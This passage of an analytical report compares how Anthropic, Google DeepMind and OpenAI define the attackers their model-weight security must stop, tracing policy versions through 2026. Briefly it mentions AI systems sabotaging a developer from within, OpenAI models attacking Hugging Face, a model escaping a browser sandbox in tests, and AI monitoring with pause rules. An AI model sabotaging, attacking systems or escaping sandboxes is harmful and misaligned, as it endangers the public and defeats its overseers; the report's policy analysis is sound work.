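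The promise about states was weak. Anthropic never put a figure on "significant", and an intelligence agency may consider a sum small even if a company would not. An appendix offered only "some defense against state-level attackers". But the clause covered every state attacker, including one that had picked Anthropic as its target, and it gave outsiders a basis for asking the company how much a government would have to spend to steal a particular model.

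A footnote excluded from the non-state category about ten non-state actors with "state-level resourcing or backing", which Anthropic didn't name. Anthropic expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first, and left the destructive abilities of states and these groups for higher levels. Its early sketch of ASL-4 set a far more demanding standard, under which theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors" even if a significant number of employees and the model itself helped the thief.

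Anthropic backed the ASL-3 promise with a list of controls based on RAND's then-unpublished report on securing weights. Several of these controls were aimed at staff. More than one person would have to approve sensitive actions, employees would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and a dedicated team of testers with access to the company's designs and code would look for ways an insider could get past the controls.

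### Version 2.0: the ASL-3 Security Standard

A year later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (15 October 2024) changed "ASL" to mean a set of safeguards instead of a type of model. A model that crossed a capability threshold would need the matching safeguards. The main threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that could do this needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

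The standard spelled out "most attackers". In scope were:

- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups;
- terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- internal employees;
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Out of scope were:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a novel attack chain (a new sequence of break-in steps) or by compromising an insider;
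- about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attack chains using zero-days.

Whether Anthropic promises to defend against a state depends on how the state attacks. A government that sends the same phishing email to thousands of companies is in scope, but one that writes an email specifically for Anthropic's engineers is probably not. A government that wants a particular model will presumably target the company that has it, so the states covered are mostly those that gain access to the weights without having set out to get them.

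In its changelog, Anthropic describes this as having "clarified which actors are in and out of scope", and the list is much more precise than the old wording. But version 2.0 no longer included the promise that states could not steal the weights without significant expense. A state would still have to spend something to get past defences built against criminals.

Anthropic also replaced the detailed controls with four requirements: to map the likely threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how the standard would be met on other companies' machines. It expected this work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It described the controls it had in mind separately, in the policy's public changelog, including decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders. Anthropic (2026) calls these "non-binding descriptions" of its plans.

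### Why the policy left out targeted state attacks

Anthropic's one stated reason for excluding both groups was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is a gain test of the kind described earlier, and the reasoning is fairly strong for biological weapons. An ASL-3 model is dangerous because it gives a novice some of the knowledge of a trained scientist. A state that can run a targeted operation against an AI company can also hire trained scientists, so the stolen model adds little to what it could already do. Anthropic promised a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was well short of the ASL-4 thresholds.

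In October 2024 Anthropic said it was still working on those thresholds, so it could not yet test a model against a defined level of help to states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1 of 31 March, added a threshold called CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for instance by enabling a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approach the level of a world-class state programme. The delay probably did little harm, because no Anthropic model was under ASL-3 in the meantime.

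A more serious problem is that the test left out cyberattacks. They had no capability threshold in any of these versions, only a promise of "ongoing assessment", so a model could have made a state's hackers much more effective and still have passed.

Anthropic did set a threshold for AI research, but it later lowered the security required for part of it. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected that a model able to automate an entry-level researcher's job at the company, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, would need protection from states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 kept protection from states for dramatic acceleration but required only ASL-3 security for the automated researcher. A government with its own AI programme would have obvious uses for an automated researcher, so stealing one would very likely increase its abilities.

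The reasoning also covers only the state that commits the theft. A government could pass the weights to a militia it sponsors, or store them insecurely and lose them to someone else. The weights might then reach the novices the ASL-3 threshold concerns.

### Which employees the May 2025 change excluded

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included employees among the attackers in scope, and a footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 changed the footnote to exclude "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so an insider no longer had to meet both conditions to fall outside the standard.

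The new footnote also defined "sophisticated" by an insider's access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who "can request time-limited access" to them. A basic insider is anyone else in the company. The table applies both footnotes to invented cases.

| Who tries to get the weights | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
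|---|---|---|
| An office manager without access to systems that process weights, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| The same office manager, recruited by a foreign intelligence service | In scope, unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| A researcher who can request temporary access and has a grudge | In scope | Out of scope |
| An engineer with permanent access, bribed by a criminal gang | In scope | Unclear: the gang is in scope, the engineer is not |
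| An engineer with permanent access, trained and equipped by a foreign service | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A criminal gang using a researcher's stolen password | In scope | In scope |

Anthropic's remaining commitment on insiders covers the employees least able to steal the weights. An office manager has a badge, a company laptop and some knowledge of the building, but would still have to break into the systems that hold the weights, much as an outsider would. A researcher with a grudge already has most of the access needed. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, so ASL-3 from version 2.2 onwards covers less than RAND's SL3, though people could easily take both to mean "secure against everyone but states".

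The number of employees Anthropic excluded depends on what counts as a system that processes weights, which the policy doesn't define. Every server that answers a Claude user's question processes weights, so on a broad reading the exclusion covers anyone who can log in to such a server. Replacing permanent access with temporary access on request is good security practice, but it wouldn't reduce the number of excluded employees, because the definition covers both.

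In its changelog, Anthropic gave a separate argument for the change for each of the two capability thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried mainly that many people would get access to a model without effective safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stealing weights.

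The jailbreak argument works if a stolen copy stays with the thief. If the thief posts it online, many people get an unguarded model at once and nobody can take it back, whereas Anthropic expects to strengthen its filters against a newly found jailbreak within days or weeks. The argument also applies to theft by anyone, so it is a reason to worry less about criminal gangs too, yet Anthropic kept those in scope. Anthropic's report on ASL-3, published the same month, says stolen weights give "persistent and unfettered access" to the model, the kind of access that the harmful uses Anthropic feared would need.

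The argument about small numbers is better, but its strength depends on how many employees have access. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 2 per cent with 100 employees and about 18 per cent with 1,000. Anthropic didn't publish how many people it had in mind.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the company's defences, mentioning more than 100 new security controls and describing a handful in detail.

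The most unusual control is a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights, similar to the physical limit that RAND recommends at SL4. It slows a thief down and gives the company a chance to notice and block unusual traffic. If the limit is tight enough, it works even against an attacker who has already taken over much of the network. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and expected to make it that tight "over time", so in May 2025 it did not yet protect against such an attacker. Anthropic also described the control as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

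Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Company devices can run only approved software, a restriction that Anthropic said blocks "less sophisticated malware". Changes to sensitive code require extra review and cryptographic signatures, and Claude helps to review the routine ones. Security staff made up 5.2 per cent of employees, within the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy had anticipated.

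Two-party control is most useful against the insiders Anthropic had just excluded. A researcher with a grudge can request access, unlike an office manager, but now needs a colleague's approval. So the footnote excluding such insiders seems to have narrowed Anthropic's promises more than its actual defences. Two employees could still defeat the control by working together, or one could tamper with the software that enforces the approvals.

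It is hard to judge from the report how well these protections would hold, because Anthropic gave no figure for the data limit and no results from attempts to steal the weights. It did say that outside audits of its early design led to "important suggestions", and it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

The report also describes the excluded attackers more loosely than the policy does. The policy excludes state programmes that target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups. The report excludes "nation-state attackers" and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", without giving a number. A criminal gang that reached APT-level skill, perhaps with the help of AI, would be out of scope in the report's summary, but in scope under the policy unless it was one of the ten or so groups. The policy's narrower exclusion should apply,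 because the policy is the actual commitment and Anthropic reprinted its wording in an appendix.

### The dispute over timing

The day after the launch, critics objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its standard just before having to meet it. The footnote mattered because the policy required Anthropic to restrict deployment of a model if the company could not show that it met the ASL-3 standard. After the change, any doubts Anthropic had about stopping a determined researcher could no longer delay the release of Claude Opus 4.

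Anthropic called the change a ["minor revision"] in its changelog and gave its reasons there. It followed its own procedure, which required it to publish new versions before they took effect and record the differences, so the change was public, though easy to miss. The critics' only evidence about the motive is the timing. Anthropic may have examined the wording closely only when it had to certify that it complied, and concluded that the footnote had never matched the threats it was worried about. Whatever its motive, Anthropic rewrote the test in the week before it had to pass it, and nothing in the policy prevented this.

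Another change had a larger effect on protection from states. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise in version 2.1. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published around the launch of Claude Opus 4, argued that the company had released a model it classified as risky without meeting a requirement it had once set itself. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, though not on the page listing its versions. When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect, it had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the safeguards, so the standard that was supposed to deal with states had no list of attackers and no controls.

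In 2026, the blogger Zvi wrote of this period in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". He thought it better to retreat from a commitment openly than to edit it silently just before a release.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* based an earlier argument about this on Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams. Its author, Habryka, meant executives at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, who control the data centres and could order their staff to take the weights from a running machine. He argued that the exclusions did not cover such an attack, because it would need neither a government nor a novel chain of zero-days. He also argued that if every company with that much capability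 counted as an excluded non-state actor, the exclusion would cover far more than ten actors. He had sent Anthropic roughly this argument a month or two before publishing it.

In its replies, including one from its deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, Anthropic said that it applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and has made no exceptions for particular hosts. It also said that the attack Habryka described is out of scope, because version 2.2 excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights.

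The first answer fits the ASL-3 report, in which Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval before anyone gets access. But controls equivalent to Anthropic's need not stop sophisticated insiders, since the standard excludes such insiders. The host's executives also have authority over the people who run those controls.

The second answer is consistent with the definition, but it changes what the rest of the list means. If anyone who can reach the machines is a sophisticated insider, the policy covers corporate espionage teams only when their employer doesn't host the weights. Readers of the policy are unlikely to guess this, particularly because the footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". Habryka called it an "extreme stretch" of the word "insider", though he accepted that the position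 was "not wholly inconsistent". He thought it meant that the policy did not cover hundreds of people outside Anthropic.

They also disagreed about how likely such an attack is. Habryka thought that a host's executives could have a motive and would succeed if they tried. As he understood Anthropic's view, a host that tried would very probably be caught. A commenter objected that Habryka had not examined the hosts' controls or shown why they would fail. Neither side published a test that would settle this. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure on RAND's scale, would make Anthropic less dependent on the host's honesty.

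### What version 3 keeps

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and had amended it four times by 8 July. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Models that could help experts develop new kinds get protections at least as strong. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this is one of the commitments that Anthropic makes whatever its competitors do. Anthropic moved protection at roughly RAND's SL4 into its recommendations for the whole industry.

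The policy no longer contains the ASL-3 Security Standard or its lists of attackers in and out of scope. Version 3.4 links to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, for an account of the protections. The policy therefore includes the exclusions of targeted state programmes and sophisticated insiders only by reference, as part of a description of what Anthropic built at that time.

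Versions 2.0 to 2.2 named attackers and required Anthropic to find controls that would stop them. Version 3.4 instead takes the existing controls as the baseline and promises "equally or more robust measures over time". If criminals get better at breaking in, Anthropic could keep this promise with defences that no longer stop them. The company expects to keep up, but says it cannot "make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

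Anthropic says that lists of controls are too rigid for future models, so it prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover. For known kinds of weapons, it recommends that developers guard against "opportunistic theft", a phrase close to its 2023 wording for ASL-2. Its own promise to maintain ASL-3 is therefore stronger than its recommendation for the industry at the same threshold.

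Anthropic does address insiders with full access at a higher threshold, for models that can automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that developers of such models restrict even their most privileged engineers and their chief executive. Its own plan relies more on detection. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders".

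The consequences of falling short have also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 security standard or find an adequate temporary substitute, it had to delete the model's weights, and it was not allowed to train comparable or stronger models until it met the standard. Version 3.4 relies on disclosure instead. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must either keep its protections in line with the latest report or disclose any noteworthy departures from it.

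## Google DeepMind's security levels for dangerous capabilities

For each dangerous capability, Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security, on a scale based on RAND's, and gives a short reason for the choice. Anthropic's framework listed which attackers were in and out of scope, but readers of Google's have to infer from the level and the reason which attackers Google means to stop.

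### How a threshold gets its security level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Three of them concern misuse. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber threshold is similar but concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks. The manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, covers models that can systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations.

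Google recommends the same security level for all three, and higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google has to judge its security acceptable before developing it further, as well as before releasing it. This makes sense because a thief can steal weights the company never released.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower "tracked" threshold for weapons, which covers harm that would be significant but not severe. Google recommends no security level for this threshold, so it has to decide case by case what security is adequate.

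### What Security Level 2+ adds

The level for the three misuse thresholds is "Security Level 2+". It starts from RAND's SL2, which is meant to stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Google then adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", and gives these examples:

- a team dedicated to insider risk;
- background and identity checks on staff with sensitive access;
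- a search of the training data for signs of tampering;
- sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, for handling untrusted inputs;
- exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers, including APT groups;
- active hunting for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

Google says only that the measures "may include" these. It adopts RAND's goals but not RAND's benchmarks, and it expects the concrete measures to change a good deal. For SL2 or SL3, RAND's goal still specifies a class of attacker to defend against, but RAND has no level 2+, so Google's own description is the only goal for that level.

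That description is ambiguous. Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups are roughly the attackers in RAND's OC3 class, which SL3 is meant to stop. If Google means to stop them too, 2+ has the same goal as SL3. But Google promises only to "address risks" from them, and it treats SL3 as a separate, higher level. In a footnote on AI research, it describes SL3 as the 2+ measures plus others that harden infrastructure, block the removal of data and prevent "unilateral access" (access by one person acting alone).

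The last of these matters most for defending against insiders. Anthropic requires a second person's approval, but its ASL-3 promise excludes the engineers whom this requirement hinders most. Google includes all insiders but does not recommend such a rule until the next level up. Google's actual defences may be better, since it says its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

The description of level 2+ doesn't mention states. Google would learn something about how it would fare against a state from the exercises imitating APT groups, but it doesn't promise to pass them. The level might cover an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, because Google doesn't distinguish insiders by who recruited them.

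*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the new Security Level 2+ as a real strengthening, especially against insiders. Google announced version 3.1 in a note added to an older blog post, Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The note mentions the tracked thresholds but not Security Level 2+.

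In version 3.1, Google also gives almost the same reasons for the higher level as it gave for SL2 in September 2025, with only small changes of wording. They explain why Google doesn't recommend more security than 2+, but not why SL2 was no longer enough.

### Weapons: the thief and the user may be different people

Google accepts that a leak of a model past the weapons threshold "could be highly damaging", because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it argues that the model would most help people with low to medium resources, who are unlikely to be able to steal it "at the level of OC3 groups". By this reasoning, anyone capable of such a theft would gain less from the model.

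This works if the thief is also the user. A lone extremist who needs a chatbot's help to culture a pathogen probably can't break into Google, but a criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them to him, or publish them if Google doesn't pay a ransom.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that would-be bioterrorists have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the model themselves. Criminal gangs have a 10 per cent chance, and one in five of their successful thefts ends with the weights becoming public. The bioterrorists are then twice as likely to get the model through a gang (2 per cent) as by stealing it themselves. Google's reason covers only direct theft by the bioterrorists.

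So the security level ought to depend on the most capable thief who might plausibly pass the model on, and on how likely that thief is to do so. A state would have reason to keep such a model to itself, but a gang that steals for money would have reason to sell it. The risk of resale justifies the measures in level 2+ against well-resourced non-state groups better than Google's stated reason does.

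Two other details weaken the argument. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders, so a "low-resourced" person on Google's staff could be a serious threat. Google has also widened the group its argument covers. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the weapons threshold concerned help to a "low-resourced actor", and Google argued that such people were unlikely to be much of a threat to the weights. Version 3.0 changed this to "low to medium resourced actors" and added the comparison with OC3. Google doesn't define "medium", and a group at the top of RAND's OC3 class might well count as medium-resourced.

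### Cyberattacks: what if a state does want the model?

Google concedes that a model past its cyberattack threshold "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It therefore can't use Anthropic's argument for leaving out states, that a stolen model wouldn't add much to what they can already do. Google argues instead that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" would limit the damage after a theft, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

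Some evidence supports the defensive half of this. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google gave its new model first to selected, trusted cyber defenders, and that Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. A month later, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had used agents built on a related model to prove security guarantees for the code library of the messaging app Signal. Where such a guarantee applies, it should also hold against an attacker with a stolen model.

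But giving defenders a model first helps them only while attackers don't have it. A state that stole the weights before the launch would eliminate that advantage. So the automated defence that Google offers as a reason for less security depends partly on keeping the weights secure. Even after defenders find a flaw, a state can use it against any hospital that hasn't installed the patch.

Google describes the adaptation as a response to the theft, but people can respond only to a theft they have noticed, and intelligence agencies try hard to keep theirs hidden. Defences would improve in general anyway, but nobody can prepare for a particular stolen model without knowing that it was stolen.

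The other half of the argument compares the innovation that SL3 or SL4 would sacrifice with the damage a state could do, but Google gives no figures for either. The conclusion may be right, since tight controls on weights do slow down the researchers who work with them, but an outsider can't check the comparison without figures. Google was franker about this in version 2.0, where it called the net costs of a theft "ambiguous" and described "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who might use the model against governments and critical infrastructure. In version 3.0 it named states but kept the recommended level at SL2.

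### Manipulation: slow harm

For manipulation, Google's reason is that the harm would come at a "lower velocity" and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google gives no examples of these defences, but they could include news outlets exposing a campaign or platforms removing fake accounts.

Slow harm leaves time to react if someone notices it. Google can't monitor a stolen copy of a model, so other people would have to detect a campaign that uses it from the campaign's effects. Some high-stakes decisions also happen on a fixed date, and exposing a campaign a month after an election would be too late to change how people voted.

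Google doesn't discuss who would steal such a model. Governments that already run influence operations are obvious candidates, and level 2+ isn't designed to stop them. But this reason is easier to accept than the one for weapons, because a society is more likely to recover from a propaganda campaign than from an engineered epidemic, and because the threshold is only exploratory.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

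Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) appeared four days before the Seoul commitments. It had its own scale of security levels, from 0 (ordinary industry practice) to 4 (weights that people generally can't access at all), with rough RAND equivalents. Even level 1 corresponded to about RAND's level 3. But Google put off assigning any of these levels to thresholds.

| Version | Security for misuse thresholds | If protections aren't ready |
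|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | A menu of levels, none assigned | Google would pause deployment or development, or add steps to keep models below the threshold |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | SL2 for weapons and cyber | Google "may" pause |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | SL2 for weapons, cyber and manipulation | Google lists examples of when the risk is acceptable |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 2+ for all three | Google lists conditions for acceptable risk |

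Version 2.0 was the first to assign each threshold a security level and give a reason for it. The accompanying post, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), said that this helped the company see where it needed the strongest protection. The company reserved the highest levels for AI research. The misuse thresholds got SL2, lower than every level listed in 2024 except ordinary practice. A reader of version 1.0 could reasonably have expected more, though Google had not promised any particular levels.

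Google's promise to pause also weakened. In 2024 Google wanted to ensure that no model would reach a threshold without appropriate security. Version 3.1 still has early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold, but Google says it may decide on the specific protections only when the model reaches it. A model could therefore have the dangerous capability for some time before the matching security is in place. However, version 3.1 dropped the words "for example" from the conditions for accepting a risk, which makes them look more like a real test than they did in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025).

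Version 3.1 also extended the security goal beyond theft to unauthorised modification, such as an attacker secretly altering a model that Google continues to use. This is why the examples for 2+ include checking training data for tampering.

Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes assessments against both critical and tracked thresholds, the structure that version 3.1 introduced.

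### Two ways around the recommended level

A Google model can pass a misuse threshold without 2+ security and still count as acceptable, as far as security is concerned. Google can "otherwise assess" that the security is adequate, for instance because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. (It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, in which case there is nothing left to steal.)

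It makes some sense for Google to compare its security with that of similar models. If a rival protects an equally dangerous model less well, a thief will probably target that model instead, and stronger security at Google does little to protect the public. But a spy who already works at Google can't simply switch to the rival, and the rival may soon improve its security. Google would also need to know how well its competitors protect their weights, and competitors mostly keep that secret.

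The bigger problem is that every company could use the same test. If three developers each protect a comparable model at SL1, each can cite the other two to call its own security adequate, however dangerous the models are. Google doesn't specify whether it would compare its security with that of the best-protected similar model, the worst-protected or the average.

Google loosened a related exception in version 3.0. Under version 2.0, Google might lower the recommended security level for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it has dropped that condition and instead compares the model with publicly available ones that have "weaker security applied". The EU code's exemption is narrower because it compares a model only with those whose weights anyone can download.

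Google also qualifies its recommendations by saying they "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them", which its 2025 post calls a collective-action problem. In version 2.0, Google warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend" on what other developers did. It removed that warning in version 3.0, so competitors' failure to act no longer gives Google an explicit reason to hold back. Their inaction can still have that effect through the comparison with similar models, because Google has less to match when other developers do less.

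All of this depends on Google's own judgement of whether its security is "adequate". The GovAI commentary criticises version 3.1 because its new governance section is one paragraph long and doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and because the framework provides for outside experts only "as needed". The commentary suggests that Google publish regular risk reports and specify when it will seek outside review, as Anthropic has done. Under version 3.1, Google aims to inform governments when a model past a threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google has judged its security adequate by comparison with its rivals', it may well conclude that it has no such risk to report.

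## What OpenAI, Meta and other developers say about attackers

OpenAI requires a long list of security controls for its most dangerous models, but its published policies don't specify how strong an outside attacker those controls should stop. Readers of Google's framework can at least infer an attacker from the security level. OpenAI's omission began to matter more in August 2026, because the company then had to protect a model that might be able to break into well-defended systems on its own. Some other developers name attackers, though often in only a few words.

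### The attackers OpenAI described in 2024

In the first version of its safety framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to tailor its security for high-risk models "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning the copying of weights out of its systems. It didn't specify who might try to copy them.

OpenAI's blog post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) describes attackers more fully, as "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" who pursue AI "with vigor", and adds that OpenAI defends against them every day. "Strategic aims" fits an intelligence service better than a ransomware gang, but the post never names governments as attackers.

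The post also explains why weights are harder to protect than other valuable files. The owner of a cryptocurrency fortune can keep the keys offline, but a developer has to decrypt its weights and load them onto machines that answer requests from the public, and its researchers need access to them too.

OpenAI proposed six kinds of protection, including chips that keep the weights encrypted until an authorised processor loads them, networks cut off from the internet for the most sensitive work, and remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data. It also wanted to keep the weights from unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and from adversaries "abusing their credentials or suborning them" (inducing them to do wrong, for example by bribery). This covers the cloud technician and nearly covers the coerced engineer, two cases that many security promises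 leave unclear.

However, OpenAI presented these measures as goals that needed more research and investment, and didn't promise to have them in place by a particular date or for a particular model.

### One security standard for every High model

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" model creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

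OpenAI requires every High model to have the security controls in an appendix, which are designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries". That phrase, like "internal or external parties" in California's law, covers every attacker but doesn't indicate how strong the controls must be. OpenAI also aligns its practices with four general standards: ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Many ordinary software companies meet one or more of these. Meeting them is useful evidence that a company manages its security competently, but none was written specifically to address the theft of a frontier model.

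The appendix requires layered defences, multifactor authentication, access only for staff who need it, logging, staff on call at all hours, attack exercises and outside audits. Its wording is weakest on insiders, since access to a High model "may require additional approvals", whereas Anthropic made a second person's approval part of its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI is firmer about changes to critical infrastructure, which several people should review.

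OpenAI almost certainly has a more detailed list of attackers than it publishes. The appendix requires the company to keep "comprehensive security threat models" that map the ways an adversary could reach or misuse a model. It promises public summaries of audit findings, but not of these threat models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked the company to discuss, as Anthropic did, which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not. OpenAI could do that without giving much away, because saying that its defences should stop OC3 operations would not reveal specific weaknesses.

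The framework is also vaguer about testing security than about testing other safeguards. For safeguards against malicious users, it suggests measuring how many resources testers need to get past them, or how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak. OpenAI says its method for security controls is "similar", but the appendix only lists practices, with no comparable measure of how much money or time a thief would need.

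Another weakness is that OpenAI applies the same security standard to models that would attract very different thieves. For biological weapons, the High threshold concerns non-state terrorists using a model that helps people with basic training. For AI research, a model meets the threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Rival developers and governments with AI programmes would have the most use for that model. The security standard is the only safeguard that OpenAI specifically requires at this threshold, so it is especially important that the standard can stop these thieves. Google, by contrast, recommends more security for models that accelerate AI research than for models that help with weapons.

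OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer". This is stricter than Google's comparison with similar models, under which matching a competitor can be enough, but a company that is only slightly more protective than a careless competitor can still have poor security.

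### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, but the new framework is more specific about controls. It lists encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, detailed logs, approval by more than one person, and default restrictions on outbound connections when a model is running.

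Under the heading "Insider threats" in the list of controls, OpenAI promises to screen and train employees and contractors and to watch for unusual activity. No heading covers outside attackers, and the framework doesn't mention criminals or intelligence services as possible thieves. The White House clause of 2023 also named insider threats but no outside attackers.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of danger for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its published list of security controls doesn't vary by tier. The middle cyber tier covers models that give substantial help to "small organizations". The top tier covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A government would probably be more interested in a top-tier model than a middle-tier one.

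This document is also the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice. The code requires developers to specify which attackers they defend against, so OpenAI may have given regulators this information without making it public.

### August 2026: a model that might be Critical

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls.

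On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It promised isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

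According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were a "significant number" of other Astra workloads, but some Astra training and testing continued in environments that met the new standard.

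OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitored. If the system raised a top-priority alarm and staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web page. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test, it found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

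### Which attackers the new controls were meant to stop

OpenAI did not name an outside attacker in any of these announcements. *Path to Astra* set out two "pathways" to severe cyber harm that OpenAI's safeguards had to cover: malicious people using Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. It did not list theft of the weights as a separate pathway.

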